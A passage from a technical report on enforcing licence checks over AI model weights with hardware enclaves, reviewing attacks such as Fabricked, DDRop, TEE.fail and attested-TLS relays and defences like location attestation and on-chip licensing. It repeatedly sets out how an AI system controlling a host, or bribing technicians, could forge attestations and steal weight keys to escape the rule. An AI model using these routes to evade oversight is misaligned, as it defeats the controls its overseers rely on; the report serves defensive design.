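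In the example, a 3 percent loss is like leaving 30 of the 1,000 accelerators idle, which costs $1,440 a day in rent. Restarting after a false alarm wouldn't take much longer. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second for encrypted transfers to one accelerator. At that rate, loading the 1,000-gigabyte model onto eight accelerators at once takes about 13 seconds, if the server's disks can read the data that fast.

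### Which attackers the manufacturers exclude

A threat model specifies which attackers a design should withstand. The threat model in AMD's 2020 SEV-SNP paper treats the hypervisor, the host's startup firmware, other virtual machines and attached devices as hostile and possibly working together. It treats AMD's own hardware and firmware, and the protected virtual machine itself, as trusted. SEV-SNP should protect data if someone removes the memory modules and examines them elsewhere, but the threat model excludes attacks on the memory connection while the virtual machine is running.

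Intel's white paper on TDX likewise excludes denial of service and physical replay from its threat model. Nvidia's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, is somewhat broader. It includes an attacker who intercepts the connection between processor and accelerator or unplugs an accelerator, but excludes one who opens the chip package.

AMD and Intel both kept to these limits when researchers attacked server memory with devices placed on the memory bus. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks were out of scope. Intel responded to two similar attacks on SGX by pointing to its 2021 paper, and did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of security flaws.

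AMD's original reason was that such attacks are very complex and require a lot of local access and resources. That argument has weakened as researchers have built cheaper devices. A better reason is that guaranteeing freshness can cause a large slowdown, which few cloud customers would accept to stop an attack they consider unlikely. Most of them worry about a hacked hypervisor or a dishonest administrator, and rely on the cloud provider to guard the building. Asad and colleagues point out that this means trusting the hardware's owner while distrusting the hypervisor's operator, although they are usually the same company.

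This division is a serious problem for a collapse rule because manufacturers designed enclaves to resist only one of the three adversaries introduced at the start, the AI system with software access.

The manufacturers have begun to add some physical protection anyway. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that requires physical access to exploit, which AMD repaired in December 2025 even though it was out of scope. AMD's firmware also now checks at startup whether two addresses lead to the same memory, as they were made to do in earlier attacks, and the attestation report shows whether the check ran. AMD lists mitigations against physical attacks for its EPYC 9006 processors but gives no details.

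Intel advises anyone who relies on an attestation to find out how well the owner guards the machine. Owners can help by identifying the certificates of the processors they control. In the example, the authoriser could accept reports only from processors that belong to the data centre's landlord, and require the landlord to keep the operator's technicians away from the racks. Enforcing the rule would then depend on the landlord's physical security as well as on the enclave.

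## Attacks on enclaves that need only software

Some attacks on enclaves require only control of the host's software, not physical access. An AI system that has taken over the hypervisor could attempt them, and so could a person who has remotely broken into the operator's administrator accounts.

The effect of such an attack on a collapse rule depends on which guarantee fails. If attackers can read an enclave's memory, they get its keys. The key to the weights lets them run the model elsewhere, and if the authoriser signs licences inside an enclave, the signing key lets them sign their own. If they can forge an attestation, the authoriser will accept a server as running the rule when it isn't. If they can write to the enclave's memory, they can change the rule, for example by adding to the list of permitted addresses.

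### Foreshadow, ÆPIC Leak and Secret Network

Two research teams independently discovered Foreshadow, an attack on Intel's SGX, and published it in August 2018. To save time, a processor starts later instructions before it finishes checking whether a program may read the data they use. If the check fails, the processor discards the results, but they leave traces in the cache that a program can detect by timing. Intel's processors did this even with enclave data, which is unencrypted in the cache. The researchers extracted whole keys without needing a bug in the enclave's program. One of them signs attestations, so the researchers could forge a report for any program. Intel updated the processors' microcode, the low-level instructions built into the chip, and replaced the attestation keys of patched machines.

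ÆPIC Leak, published in August 2022, exposed enclave data without timing measurements. The part of a processor that handles interruptions from other devices has some unused addresses. On several generations of Intel processors, reading those addresses returned data left over in an internal buffer, and some of it could come from an enclave. An attacker with administrator rights on the host could extract SGX's attestation keys within seconds. Intel again released new microcode.

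This flaw was serious for Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps the contents of its transactions private. Its nodes decrypted transactions inside SGX enclaves that all shared one master secret. In the weeks after the flaw became public, researchers joined the network with an unpatched machine and extracted the secret, which could decrypt every private transaction since the feature began. The developers then blocked vulnerable machines from joining. Replacing a master secret protects only later transactions, because the old ones stay on the blockchain, where anyone with the old secret can read them.

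The invented example has the same weakness. Each of its 125 servers needs the key to the same weights, so one unpatched server is enough for an attacker to steal them. Giving each server a different key would not help much, because the decrypted weights are the same on every server.

### Fabricked

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes a single attack that broke the confidentiality, integrity and attestation of AMD's SEV-SNP. The three ETH Zurich researchers disclosed it in April 2026. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the motherboard's startup firmware, but needs no physical access and no program inside the protected virtual machine.

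A large AMD processor consists of several smaller chips, and a network called Infinity Fabric carries data between them. The network needs new routing rules each time the server starts, because the rules depend on the motherboard and attached devices. The startup firmware writes some of these rules, even though AMD's threat model treats that firmware as hostile. The ETH group's *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains that AMD designed the network for speed and flexibility, and that in ordinary servers the firmware is trusted.

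Two mistakes made the attack possible. AMD's security processor did not check that the routing rules were locked before it set up SEV-SNP. The network also applied the rules for attached devices to the security processor's memory writes, which should have followed the rules for memory. An attacker could therefore divert the writes that fill in the table that records who owns each memory page. The security processor reported success, but the table in memory was still under the hypervisor's control.

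Forging an attestation worked every time. In a second demonstration, the researchers put a virtual machine into debug mode after it had passed attestation, so that the hypervisor could read and write all its memory. A single attempt had a 50 percent chance of success, but the virtual machine could not detect the failures. The attack took 1.59 milliseconds on average over 1,006 trials.

Either version would defeat the rule in the example. The host could start a virtual machine without the rule, give it the measurement of the agreed one, and collect the key to the weights. Or the host could run the agreed program, wait for the authoriser to check it, and then edit the list of permitted addresses.

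Even with a stolen administrator password, an AI system would have to replace the startup firmware and restart the server to do this. Many servers let administrators do both remotely, but some motherboards start only firmware that their manufacturer has signed. Schlüter and colleagues note that SEV-SNP is not tied to this protection, so the authoriser could not rely on an attestation to confirm it. The restart would also stop the model, which would then need the key again, but a forged attestation would be enough to get it.

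AMD learned of the flaw in August 2025 and released fixes for its main server processors between November 26 and December 15. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates the severity at 5.9 out of 10. That score counts only a loss of integrity, although the researchers had also read protected memory. The bulletin says the flaw affects some Zen 5 products, but it also lists fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4. Schlüter and colleagues tested only Zen 5 because they had no suitable motherboard for the older generations. They did not try the attack on a commercial cloud. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reported on the day of AMD's announcement that its servers already had the fix.

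The same group soon found a related attack, *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), which makes the security processor write values that the attacker chooses. AMD (2026) included the flaws in a May bulletin and warned that a missing lock might let an administrator run code on the security processor itself. The ETH group considers the network's configuration too complex for exhaustive testing or formal verification, so there are probably more flaws of this kind. *StackWarp* (2026) broke SEV-SNP's integrity from software through another part of the processor, which helps a program keep track of its stack (a region of working memory).

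### The TDX migration flaw

Data centres sometimes use live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server, so that they can repair or update the first one. With an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisors on the two servers handle the transfer and can read everything they transfer. With a protected one, Intel's TDX module has to encrypt the contents and check the receiving server. Version 1.5 of the module added live migration and one other feature, along with 34,862 lines of code.

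Google examined the new version with Intel's help in 2025. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, reported five vulnerabilities, one of which gave the host complete control of a protected virtual machine. When a virtual machine arrives, the module copies its settings and checks each one. One setting determines whether the host may debug the virtual machine and so read all its memory. The hypervisor could interrupt the copying, and another of the module's functions could then change this setting, which the module didn't check again at the end. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

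The attacker needs control of the hypervisor on the server that receives the virtual machine, which can also be the server that sends it. The attack doesn't depend on the startup firmware, so an AI system that controlled the host could mount it more easily than Fabricked. It works only on virtual machines whose settings allow migration. The reviewers demonstrated it on a real server, and Intel (2026) rated its complexity as low and its severity as 8.4 out of 10. The flaw affected fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6. Intel supplied fixes between September and December 2025 and announced the flaw on February 10, 2026. Google found no evidence that anyone had used it against its customers.

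The flaw is worse for a collapse rule because the host can choose when to start a migration. SecurityWeek quotes Google's researchers as saying that a migration can happen at any point in a virtual machine's life. In the example, the host could wait until the enclave had passed attestation and received the key to the weights, then start a migration. But the attestation report shows whether migration is allowed, so the authoriser can refuse any virtual machine that allows it. The operator loses little without migration, because it can stop a server that needs repair while the other 124 keep working.

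Nobody outside Intel knows whether an attack like Fabricked would work on TDX. Intel uses a closed-source program called MCHECK to confirm that the startup firmware has configured the server correctly. AMD's security processor got this check wrong. Google's reviewers did not have MCHECK's source code, and Schlüter and colleagues gave up on testing Intel's processors because the checks are undocumented. An earlier Google review of TDX did consider hostile startup firmware and found no weakness.

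### Diverted connections

Even an enclave that works perfectly can fail to protect a secret that someone sends to the wrong machine. Programs often combine attestation with the encryption protocol TLS. In this combination, called attested TLS, the enclave sends its attestation during the handshake that sets up the connection. The attestation alone does not show where the connection ends, so an attacker could carry out a relay attack by answering the connection and passing on a valid attestation from a genuine enclave.

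Designers try to prevent relay attacks by tying the attestation to the connection, for instance by including the connection's public key in it. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and other researchers analysed such methods with ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that none of the seven methods they tested prevented relay attacks. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp, and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. According to Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, the security firm Trail of Bits missed the problem in an extensive review of Meta's system.

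Sardar concludes that an attestation sent during the handshake may be unable to give a strong guarantee about the data that follows, because the two sides have not yet finished agreeing on the keys for that data. He proposes sending the attestation after the handshake instead, and he and his colleagues are still formally checking that design.

The difficulty of the attack depends on how well the enclave guards the connection's private key. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, which describes the flaw in a system called Cocos AI, says the attacker must first extract this key, either with physical access or through an advanced side-channel attack. Willems, Brighindi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that this kind of attestation fails in practice even without physical access. The key could leak through an ordinary programming mistake, or someone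 outside the enclave might have a copy because they supplied it, as Sardar (2026) points out. Software side-channel attacks are also a current problem. Intel responded to one on TDX in *TDXRay* (2026), saying that software inside the enclave can prevent such leaks if programmers follow Intel's guidance.

Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* accepts the finding. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists a severity of 7.5 out of 10 and no complete workaround. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the hardware is sound and that only this way of tying attestation to a connection needs replacing. He works for Anjuna, which sells a different design, but the distinction is correct, so a firmware update from AMD or Intel can't solve the problem.

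In the example, the authoriser encrypts the key to the weights with the public key in the enclave's attestation. Relaying the attestation doesn't help the operator as long as the matching private key stays inside the enclave. If the private key leaks, the operator can keep one server that follows the rule to produce genuine attestations, and use the key to the weights on another server that has no rule. A list of approved processors would not reveal this, because the attestation comes from an approved one. The enclave should therefore create a new pair of keys for each request and erase the old pair, so that a stolen key soon becomes useless.

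### What a patch repairs and how the authoriser can tell

A patch protects only the machines where it is installed, and an operator who wants to break the rule has a reason not to install it. The authoriser can refuse attestations that list outdated firmware. But the firmware reports its own version, so an attacker who controls old firmware could try to make it report a newer one.

In AMD's first protected virtual machines, each processor signed its attestations with the same key under every firmware version. An attacker could therefore reinstall old firmware, extract the key and forge a report for the newest version. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) showed that keys could be extracted and that software fixes were therefore not enough.

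SEV-SNP uses a different key for each firmware version. In simplified form, the processor hashes a root secret 255 − v times to get the secret for version v. Version 20 receives the result of 235 hashes, and version 21 the result of 234. Version 21 can calculate the older secret by hashing once more, but version 20 can't calculate the newer one, because nobody can run a hash function backwards. A server with old firmware therefore can't sign as a patched one unless someone learns the root secret.

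Shen and Qin (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026) extracted that secret from the EPYC 7003, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, using only software. The attacker must control the host and be able to reinstall old firmware. AMD had blocked reads of the circuits that store the secret but had not properly blocked writes, and writing to them was enough to work out the secret. An attacker can then forge an attestation for any firmware version.

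AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first step of the attack a legacy problem that firmware has prevented since 2021. AMD told the researchers that it did not believe the second step required any action, because the attack depends on the older flaw. This is a weak answer for a collapse rule, because a dishonest operator can choose to install the old firmware, extract the secret and then pass as patched. The authoriser would do better to refuse this generation of processors altogether.

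For Intel's processors, the authoriser also has to request the right reference data. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, anyone who asked for "early" updates could get data reflecting the February 2026 fixes on the day of the announcement. Verifiers who use the default setting will not get it until February 10, 2027. Until then, they may accept a server with the migration flaw as up to date. The delay gives honest operators time to install the fix, but it also gives dishonest operators time to exploit the flaw.

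| Flaw | What the authoriser can require | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | SEV-SNP firmware version 29 or later (EPYC 7003), 28 (EPYC 8004 and 9004) or 5 (EPYC 9005) | Secrets that leaked before the update |
| Root secret of the EPYC 7003 | A newer processor | Similar flaws in newer processors that nobody has found yet |
| TDX migration flaw | Migration switched off, and at least module version 1.5.24, 1.5.25 or 2.0.14, depending on the processor | Flaws that Intel announced later |
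| Diverted connections | A new pair of keys, created inside the enclave, for each request | Theft of the private key while it is in use |

AMD released fixes for Fabricked at least 120 days before the attack was announced. During those months, an authoriser had no public reason to require them. An authoriser can avoid depending on announcements by always requiring the latest firmware, but this interrupts the operator more often.

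An update cannot undo the leak of a secret. If the key to the weights may have leaked, the authoriser can encrypt the weights again with a new key, but anyone who has the old key and the old file can still run the model. If a processor's root secret has leaked, the manufacturer has to revoke its certificates, and every verifier has to check the list of revoked certificates. The processor can then never pass attestation again. Revocation also depends on somebody reporting the theft, which a thief would not do. After the 2019 attack, the researchers gave AMD the keys they had extracted so that it could revoke the certificates.

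New flaws keep appearing. In August 2026, Intel (2026) announced three more that its staff had found in the TDX module. They affected versions up to 1.5.28 on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons, including the version that had fixed the migration flaw. Google Cloud warned that the wider group of TDX flaws announced that day could let a hostile host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. The same day, Intel (2026) reported that its software for checking attestations could return too little detail, so the authoriser has to keep its own computers updated too.

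Blockchains also depend on these updates. Allen and colleagues report that trusted computing now helps to build nearly half of Ethereum's blocks. Flashbots, a company that runs some of this infrastructure on TDX, wrote in *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) that it had patched its affected systems before the August announcement. It considered its block-building network safe even before the remaining servers had the patch, because everyone with administrator rights there was trusted. A collapse rule can't rely on trusted administrators, because the operator is one of the adversaries.

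AI systems are already useful for finding such flaws. Google's reviewers used the company's Gemini model to help analyse the TDX code, and the 2026 benchmarks described earlier showed that AI agents can exploit many flaws in smart contracts. Smart contracts are much smaller and easier to test than processor firmware, so agents may not be as successful against firmware. But an AI system trying to escape a collapse rule needs only one flaw that works on its own server.

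## Attacks on enclaves that need physical access

In the invented example, the operator's technicians can open the racks. This physical access gives the operator a way around the rule that an administrator's password wouldn't, and manufacturers mostly can't fix the weakness with an update. An AI system could do the same if it persuaded or paid a technician to help. It would need the technician only briefly, because in the newest of these attacks someone installs a small circuit board once and the remaining steps are done in software.

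### What an interposer does

A server's working memory is on modules that plug into slots. A memory interposer is a circuit board that sits between a module and its slot, so everything the processor reads from or writes to that module passes through the board. A passive interposer only records this traffic, while an active one also changes it.

Server enclaves use deterministic encryption, so an attacker can recognise repeated data in the recorded traffic without decrypting it. Suppose a program signs a message with a secret key. To save time, it first fills a small table with intermediate results, then reads a table entry for each piece of the key. An attacker who recorded each entry's ciphertext when it was written can recognise the entry when the program reads it, and so learn that piece of the key. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recovered one of Intel's attestation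 keys this way from a single signing operation. The usual defence against side channels, writing code whose timing doesn't depend on the secret, doesn't prevent this attack.

Active interposers exploit the lack of freshness. If the interposer redirects or blocks a write, the processor later reads the old data as if it were current.

These attacks used to be expensive. In the 2020 paper *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues worked out what a program was doing by recording only the memory addresses it used, which are not encrypted. Chuang and colleagues, citing this paper, put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. They built their own setup from second-hand parts for less than $1,000.

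### Five attacks since 2024

BadRAM, the first of the five attacks, changes a memory module's record of its own size and needs no interposer. Every module stores this record on a small configuration chip, which the processor reads at startup. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) made a module appear larger than it was. The extra addresses led to memory already in use, so an attacker could reach protected data through them. SecurityWeek puts the equipment cost at $10. The server maker MiTAC Computing dates AMD's bulletin on the flaw to December 9, 2024, and lists firmware updates that fix it. According to *Rogue Memory*, a summary of the research, Intel's TDX and server SGX already checked for duplicate addresses at startup.

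Battering RAM instead creates duplicate addresses with an interposer board. The board can behave normally while the server starts and redirect memory traffic afterwards, so a check at startup doesn't find it. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, reports that the board cost less than 50 euros and that an attack leaves no trace.

WireTap became public at about the same time. Its researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that WireTap mainly breaks confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity. Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Within a month, TEE.fail extended WireTap's method to the current type, DDR5. DDRop then brought active attacks to DDR5 in September 2026.

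| Attack | Products broken | Access needed | Equipment cost | Guarantee lost | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (December 2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | Brief access to a memory module | About $10 | Integrity and attestation | AMD issued firmware fixes |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Server SGX and SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Fitting an active interposer | Under €50 | Confidentiality and integrity | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
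| WireTap (October 2025) | Server SGX, with DDR4 | Fitting a passive interposer | About $1,000 | Confidentiality, and through it attestation | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Fitting a passive interposer | Under $1,000 | Confidentiality, and through it attestation on Intel | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| DDRop (September 2026) | TDX, server SGX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Fitting an active interposer once, for a few minutes | $159 in parts | Freshness, and through it integrity; on TDX also confidentiality and attestation | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

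All five attacks also require control of the host's software, which the operator in the example already has. The operator could gain 5 million dollars from a breach, so even the most expensive of these setups would cost very little by comparison.

Updates don't help much either. Chuang and colleagues extracted the Intel key from a machine that passed attestation as fully up to date. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack applies to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6. Intel told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors through a microcode update.

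An attack that at first needs physical access may later become possible through software alone. In August 2026, researchers from Birmingham and Durham created duplicate memory addresses using only a script, as Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) reported. Several manufacturers sell consumer memory modules whose configuration chip any program with enough rights can overwrite. The script overwrote this chip, restarted the computer and switched off its antivirus software. The researchers also showed that the duplicate addresses let an attacker read data from enclaves that Windows was supposed to protect. These were not the server enclaves in the example, and AMD's startup check should detect the duplicates. But an authoriser should still insist on modules with a write-protected configuration chip, because otherwise an AI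 system with software access might be able to carry out the attack without a technician.

### DDRop

DDRop's interposer causes the memory module to discard a write without the processor detecting it, so the processor continues as if the new data had been stored. De Meulemeester and colleagues list parts costing $159 per device for a batch of ten, excluding labour and development. They have published the design and the code.

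Earlier devices for attacking DDR5 memory were bulky, could only record traffic, and had to slow the memory down so old laboratory equipment could keep up. DDRop is a compact board that runs at the memory's normal speed. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers consider it the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read its data.

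The attack on TDX uses page tables, which record where each part of a virtual machine's data is in physical memory. A hypervisor that could edit these tables could give one virtual machine access to another's memory, so TDX encrypts the tables and lets only Intel's TDX module change them. The module first fills each new page table with empty entries, but DDRop drops these writes. Whatever the attacker had placed in that memory beforehand stays there, and TDX treats it as a genuine page table. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any address in the server's memory. This step worked every time, and it doesn't require a mistake in the victim's software.

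The researchers used this access to switch another virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of success. They then restored the original settings, so the virtual machine kept running and its attestation showed nothing unusual.

They also forged an attestation. The attacker starts a virtual machine containing any program, then replaces the machine's measurement with that of a trusted program. When the machine requests an attestation, the TDX module signs a report with the false measurement. The signature is genuine, so checking it doesn't reveal the forgery.

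Either result would give the operator the key to the weights, as Fabricked would. The operator would need an interposer in only one of the 125 servers.

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the attack had a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP than on Intel's TDX. The researchers could interfere with protected virtual machines on SEV-SNP, but they demonstrated forged attestations only on TDX. This is not a strong reason to choose AMD, because SEV-SNP also lacks freshness, and TEE.fail extracted signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD's newest processors.

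### Confidential GPUs and blockchain networks

TEE.fail also affected Nvidia's confidential accelerators, although the researchers did not break into the accelerators. Anyone checking such a system receives one report for the accelerator and one for its confidential virtual machine. Chuang and colleagues used Intel's key to sign a false report for the virtual machine, then added a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer and presented it as their own. Two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, passed attestation while running without any protection.

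In the example, the authoriser might therefore receive 1,000 genuine accelerator reports while the model runs on other accelerators that never check a licence. A valid report is weak evidence unless the authoriser can also tell which server the accelerator is in.

Blockchain networks are especially exposed because many let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is located. The operator therefore has physical access to an enclave that is supposed to keep the operator out. Chuang and colleagues examined BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks for Ethereum and handles millions of dollars a month. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users without anyone noticing.

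Secret Network, which had already lost its master secret to a software attack, was vulnerable again. The researchers read a node's private key directly from its enclave, this time without needing a forged attestation, and used it to obtain the network's master key. Better protection for Intel's attestation keys would not have prevented this. It also would not protect the key to the weights in the example, because that key is in ordinary server memory too.

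### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the attacks work, but they say physical access is outside their published threat models. AMD rejects mitigations for this reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, and Intel repeated its earlier response to WireTap and Battering RAM in its TEE.fail announcement.

The researchers answer that manufacturers and cloud companies sell confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider, whose staff can open the servers. A slide in the BadRAM presentation summarizes this pitch as "TEEs lock out the cloud provider". German plans for electronic patient records also rely on enclaves, and heise online's *BadRAM* says the technology is meant to protect even against malicious administrators. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways an attacker might get access to a server: by working as an employee or contractor,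 by tampering with the server before delivery, or by using a government's legal powers.

The manufacturers did document the limit but, as the researchers point out, much of the advertising ignores it. An authoriser should go by the documents, because they exclude attacks by someone with physical access, which the operator has.

### Guarding the building

If the hardware can't resist someone who opens the server, somebody has to control who can open it. In the example, the data centre's landlord could take away the technicians' keys and do all repairs with its own staff. This would stop the operator from fitting an interposer after the servers arrive, but not from delivering servers that already contain one. To prevent that too, the landlord would have to buy the servers itself or inspect them thoroughly first.

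Later inspections are laborious. Chuang and colleagues note that Intel requires at least eight memory modules for TDX, so the 125 servers have at least 1,000 slots where an interposer could be. If one server contains an interposer, an inspector who opens ten servers at random has only an 8 percent chance of finding it. Opening all 125 at ten minutes each would take about 21 hours and would give a dishonest inspector 125 more opportunities to tamper with one.

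Guards are still worth having because an interposer can't be installed over the internet. If an AI system needs an accomplice to install one, a rule that two people must be present whenever anyone opens a server means the system has to persuade two people instead of one. The rule doesn't protect against an operator who employs both people.

### Proving where a machine stands

Guards at the hall are useless if the operator can run the model elsewhere and pretend that it is in the hall. An ordinary attestation shows which program is running, but not where. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, adds this information using the unique number of each processor:

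1. The organisation that guards the machines reads the number of each processor from data that the manufacturer has signed.
2. It signs a certificate for that number.
3. When a server sends an attestation, the authoriser checks it in the usual way and then compares the processor's number with the certificate.

A report from a processor in the operator's workshop fails the comparison even if the operator has stolen that processor's attestation key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the processor's number. The comparison takes about five milliseconds. If a server leaves the hall, the organisation can revoke the server's certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

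Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD lets registered cloud companies sign attestations with keys that identify the company. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) use a separate security chip in the server, with a certificate from the cloud provider, and tie the chip's report to the enclave's. They tested this on Google's servers. Sakurai objects that the extra chip has its own security flaws and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds per report. That delay would hardly matter for a licence that the authoriser renews every ten minutes.

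None of these schemes can detect an interposer inside the hall. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who have access to the guarded machines or who tampered with them before delivery. Someone who extracts an attestation key from a listed processor during a brief visit can also sign false reports elsewhere under that processor's number. The landlord can reduce this risk by resetting the processor's identity data when it installs the server and revoking the certificate if it suspects a break-in.

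The larger problem is who signs the certificates. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud provider would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own machines. That is plausible for a provider with many customers. But if an AI company owns the data centre, the certificate only proves that the machine is held by the company the rule is supposed to bind.

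In the Proof of Cloud Alliance, several independent organisations partly address this problem by keeping a joint register of where each processor is located. Adding a machine requires evidence, such as a visit by members, and a majority vote. Sakurai considers this burdensome compared with letting each organisation sign for its own machines. For a collapse rule, the extra work is probably justified, because an operator can't add its own machine to the register without convincing the others.

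### Detecting interposers and checking memory

A startup check can find duplicate addresses only if they exist when it runs. It therefore works against BadRAM but not against an interposer that creates them later, or against DDRop, which doesn't create them at all. The older DDR5 devices might be detectable because they need slower memory, but DDRop doesn't need it. Repeating the check while the server runs would give the attacker less time, but an attacker who could predict the checks could switch the board off during each one.

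Better protection of the memory contents would be more reliable. To counter attacks like Battering RAM, Intel recommends TDX's optional mode, which adds a check code to each line of memory. DDRop demonstrates enabling debug mode on another virtual machine only in the default mode, but forging an attestation works in both modes, because the attacker's virtual machine and its control data use the same encryption key. The optional mode therefore keeps the operator from tampering with the agreed virtual machine in this way, but not from starting a false one and requesting the key to the weights. Check codes also don't stop a passive interposer, because it doesn't change anything in memory.

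Stopping both kinds of attack requires encryption that varies with every write and a check that the data is current. Early SGX had both, but only for small amounts of memory. Chuang and colleagues call for research on providing them for large amounts, and expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future.

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) might be an improvement. *CCX* (2026) explains that CCA's memory encryption may include checks for correctness and freshness, and that its threat model covers some physical attacks, such as probing the memory. Makers of Arm chips can leave the encryption checks out, so an authoriser would have to find out what a particular chip does rather than rely on the name of the architecture. Sakurai had to test on an emulator because no production hardware with CCA was available.

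### Hardware security modules

A hardware security module is a small computer that stores and uses cryptographic keys inside a sealed case. Banks use them to check card PINs. The better ones surround the electronics with a fine mesh of wires and add sensors for temperature and voltage. If someone drills through the mesh or freezes the module, it erases its keys. The strictest level of the American standard FIPS 140-3 requires this kind of protection on all sides. The processor, the memory and the connection between them are inside the case, so there is no exposed slot for an interposer.

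A module is fast enough to issue the licences. With ten-minute licences, the example needs 144,000 a day, or fewer than two a second, and ordinary modules can sign hundreds or thousands of messages a second. The authoriser could put a module in the operator's hall, together with the program that compares addresses with the list, so that the licences would not depend on an internet connection. The operator could still feed the module false network records. It could also cut the module's power, but that would stop the licences.

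A failed battery or a cooling fault might also look like an attack and trigger the erasure, so the authoriser needs a second module or a backup of the keys somewhere else. Otherwise, one false alarm could stop all 1,000 accelerators until somebody installed a replacement.

The main limitation is that a language model doesn't fit in the module. It needs eight accelerators with their own power and cooling, and a whole server sealed in such a case would be difficult to repair and cool. The module can withhold the key to the weights, but once it releases the key to a server, the key is in ordinary server memory, where the operator's interposer can reach it. To avoid this, the accelerators would have to receive the key directly and have their own protection against tampering.

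## Building the rule into the chip

In the invented example, each accelerator could check its own licence inside the chip instead of relying on the server around it. The operator could then no longer use a device on the server's memory to keep the accelerators running. Researchers have published designs for this kind of check that use a firmware update, thousands of small circuits on the chip, or a second processor in a sealed case.

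### Licensing through a firmware update

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its hardware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, proposed adding a licence check to it, so that AI chips already in data centres could receive the check as an update. It would work as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it confirms that the manufacturer signed the firmware.
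2. The firmware looks for a licence, a small file that names one chip, has its own number and allows a certain quantity of clock cycles.
3. It checks the regulator's signature and the chip's identity. It also checks that the licence has a higher number than any the chip has used before.
4. It permanently records the licence number and adds the cycles to a meter.
5. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

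Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip loses any unused cycles when it powers off.

The chip doesn't have to contact the regulator before it accepts a licence, so the owner can load several in advance. But the owner could hoard licences and keep the chip running after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more only after the chip attests that it has used the earlier ones.

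| Hardware feature | Purpose | Importance, according to Petrie |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check on the firmware and protection against rollback | Keeps out altered firmware and old versions without the licence check | High |
| Permanent memory that the owner can't rewrite | Stores the chip's identity and the licences it has used | High, unless the chip requests a new licence at every start |
| Attestation | Shows that the chip has the new firmware and is using up its licences | Medium |
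| Several meters | Makes it harder to falsify the count | Medium |
| Protection against tampering, or evidence of it | Destroys the chip during an attack, or lets inspectors notice one | Medium |

Petrie inferred from Nvidia's documentation that the H100, a data-centre accelerator, already had both features of high importance. He could not tell how much of its permanent memory was free. This memory consists of tiny fuses, each of which the chip can burn only once, and he guessed that tens or hundreds might be unused. If each licence burns one fuse, 100 fuses would last almost two years with weekly licences, but less than 17 hours with the 10-minute licences in the example. For such short licences, the chip would have to send the authoriser a random number each time.

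Petrie estimated in 2024 that a robust version would take six months to develop and could be in use within a year. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still listed hardware-enforced licences among the mechanisms that had no working prototype.

This design is vulnerable because a single program, signed with the manufacturer's key, does all the checking. Anyone who steals the key or persuades an employee to misuse it can sign firmware that doesn't check for a licence. An official release that left out the check by mistake would have the same effect on every chip that still accepts it. In 2021, Nvidia released a test driver that accidentally removed a limit on cryptocurrency mining from some graphics cards. The company withdrew the driver, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it. Petrie thought the mining limit was probably harder to build than a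 licence check.

### Thousands of security blocks

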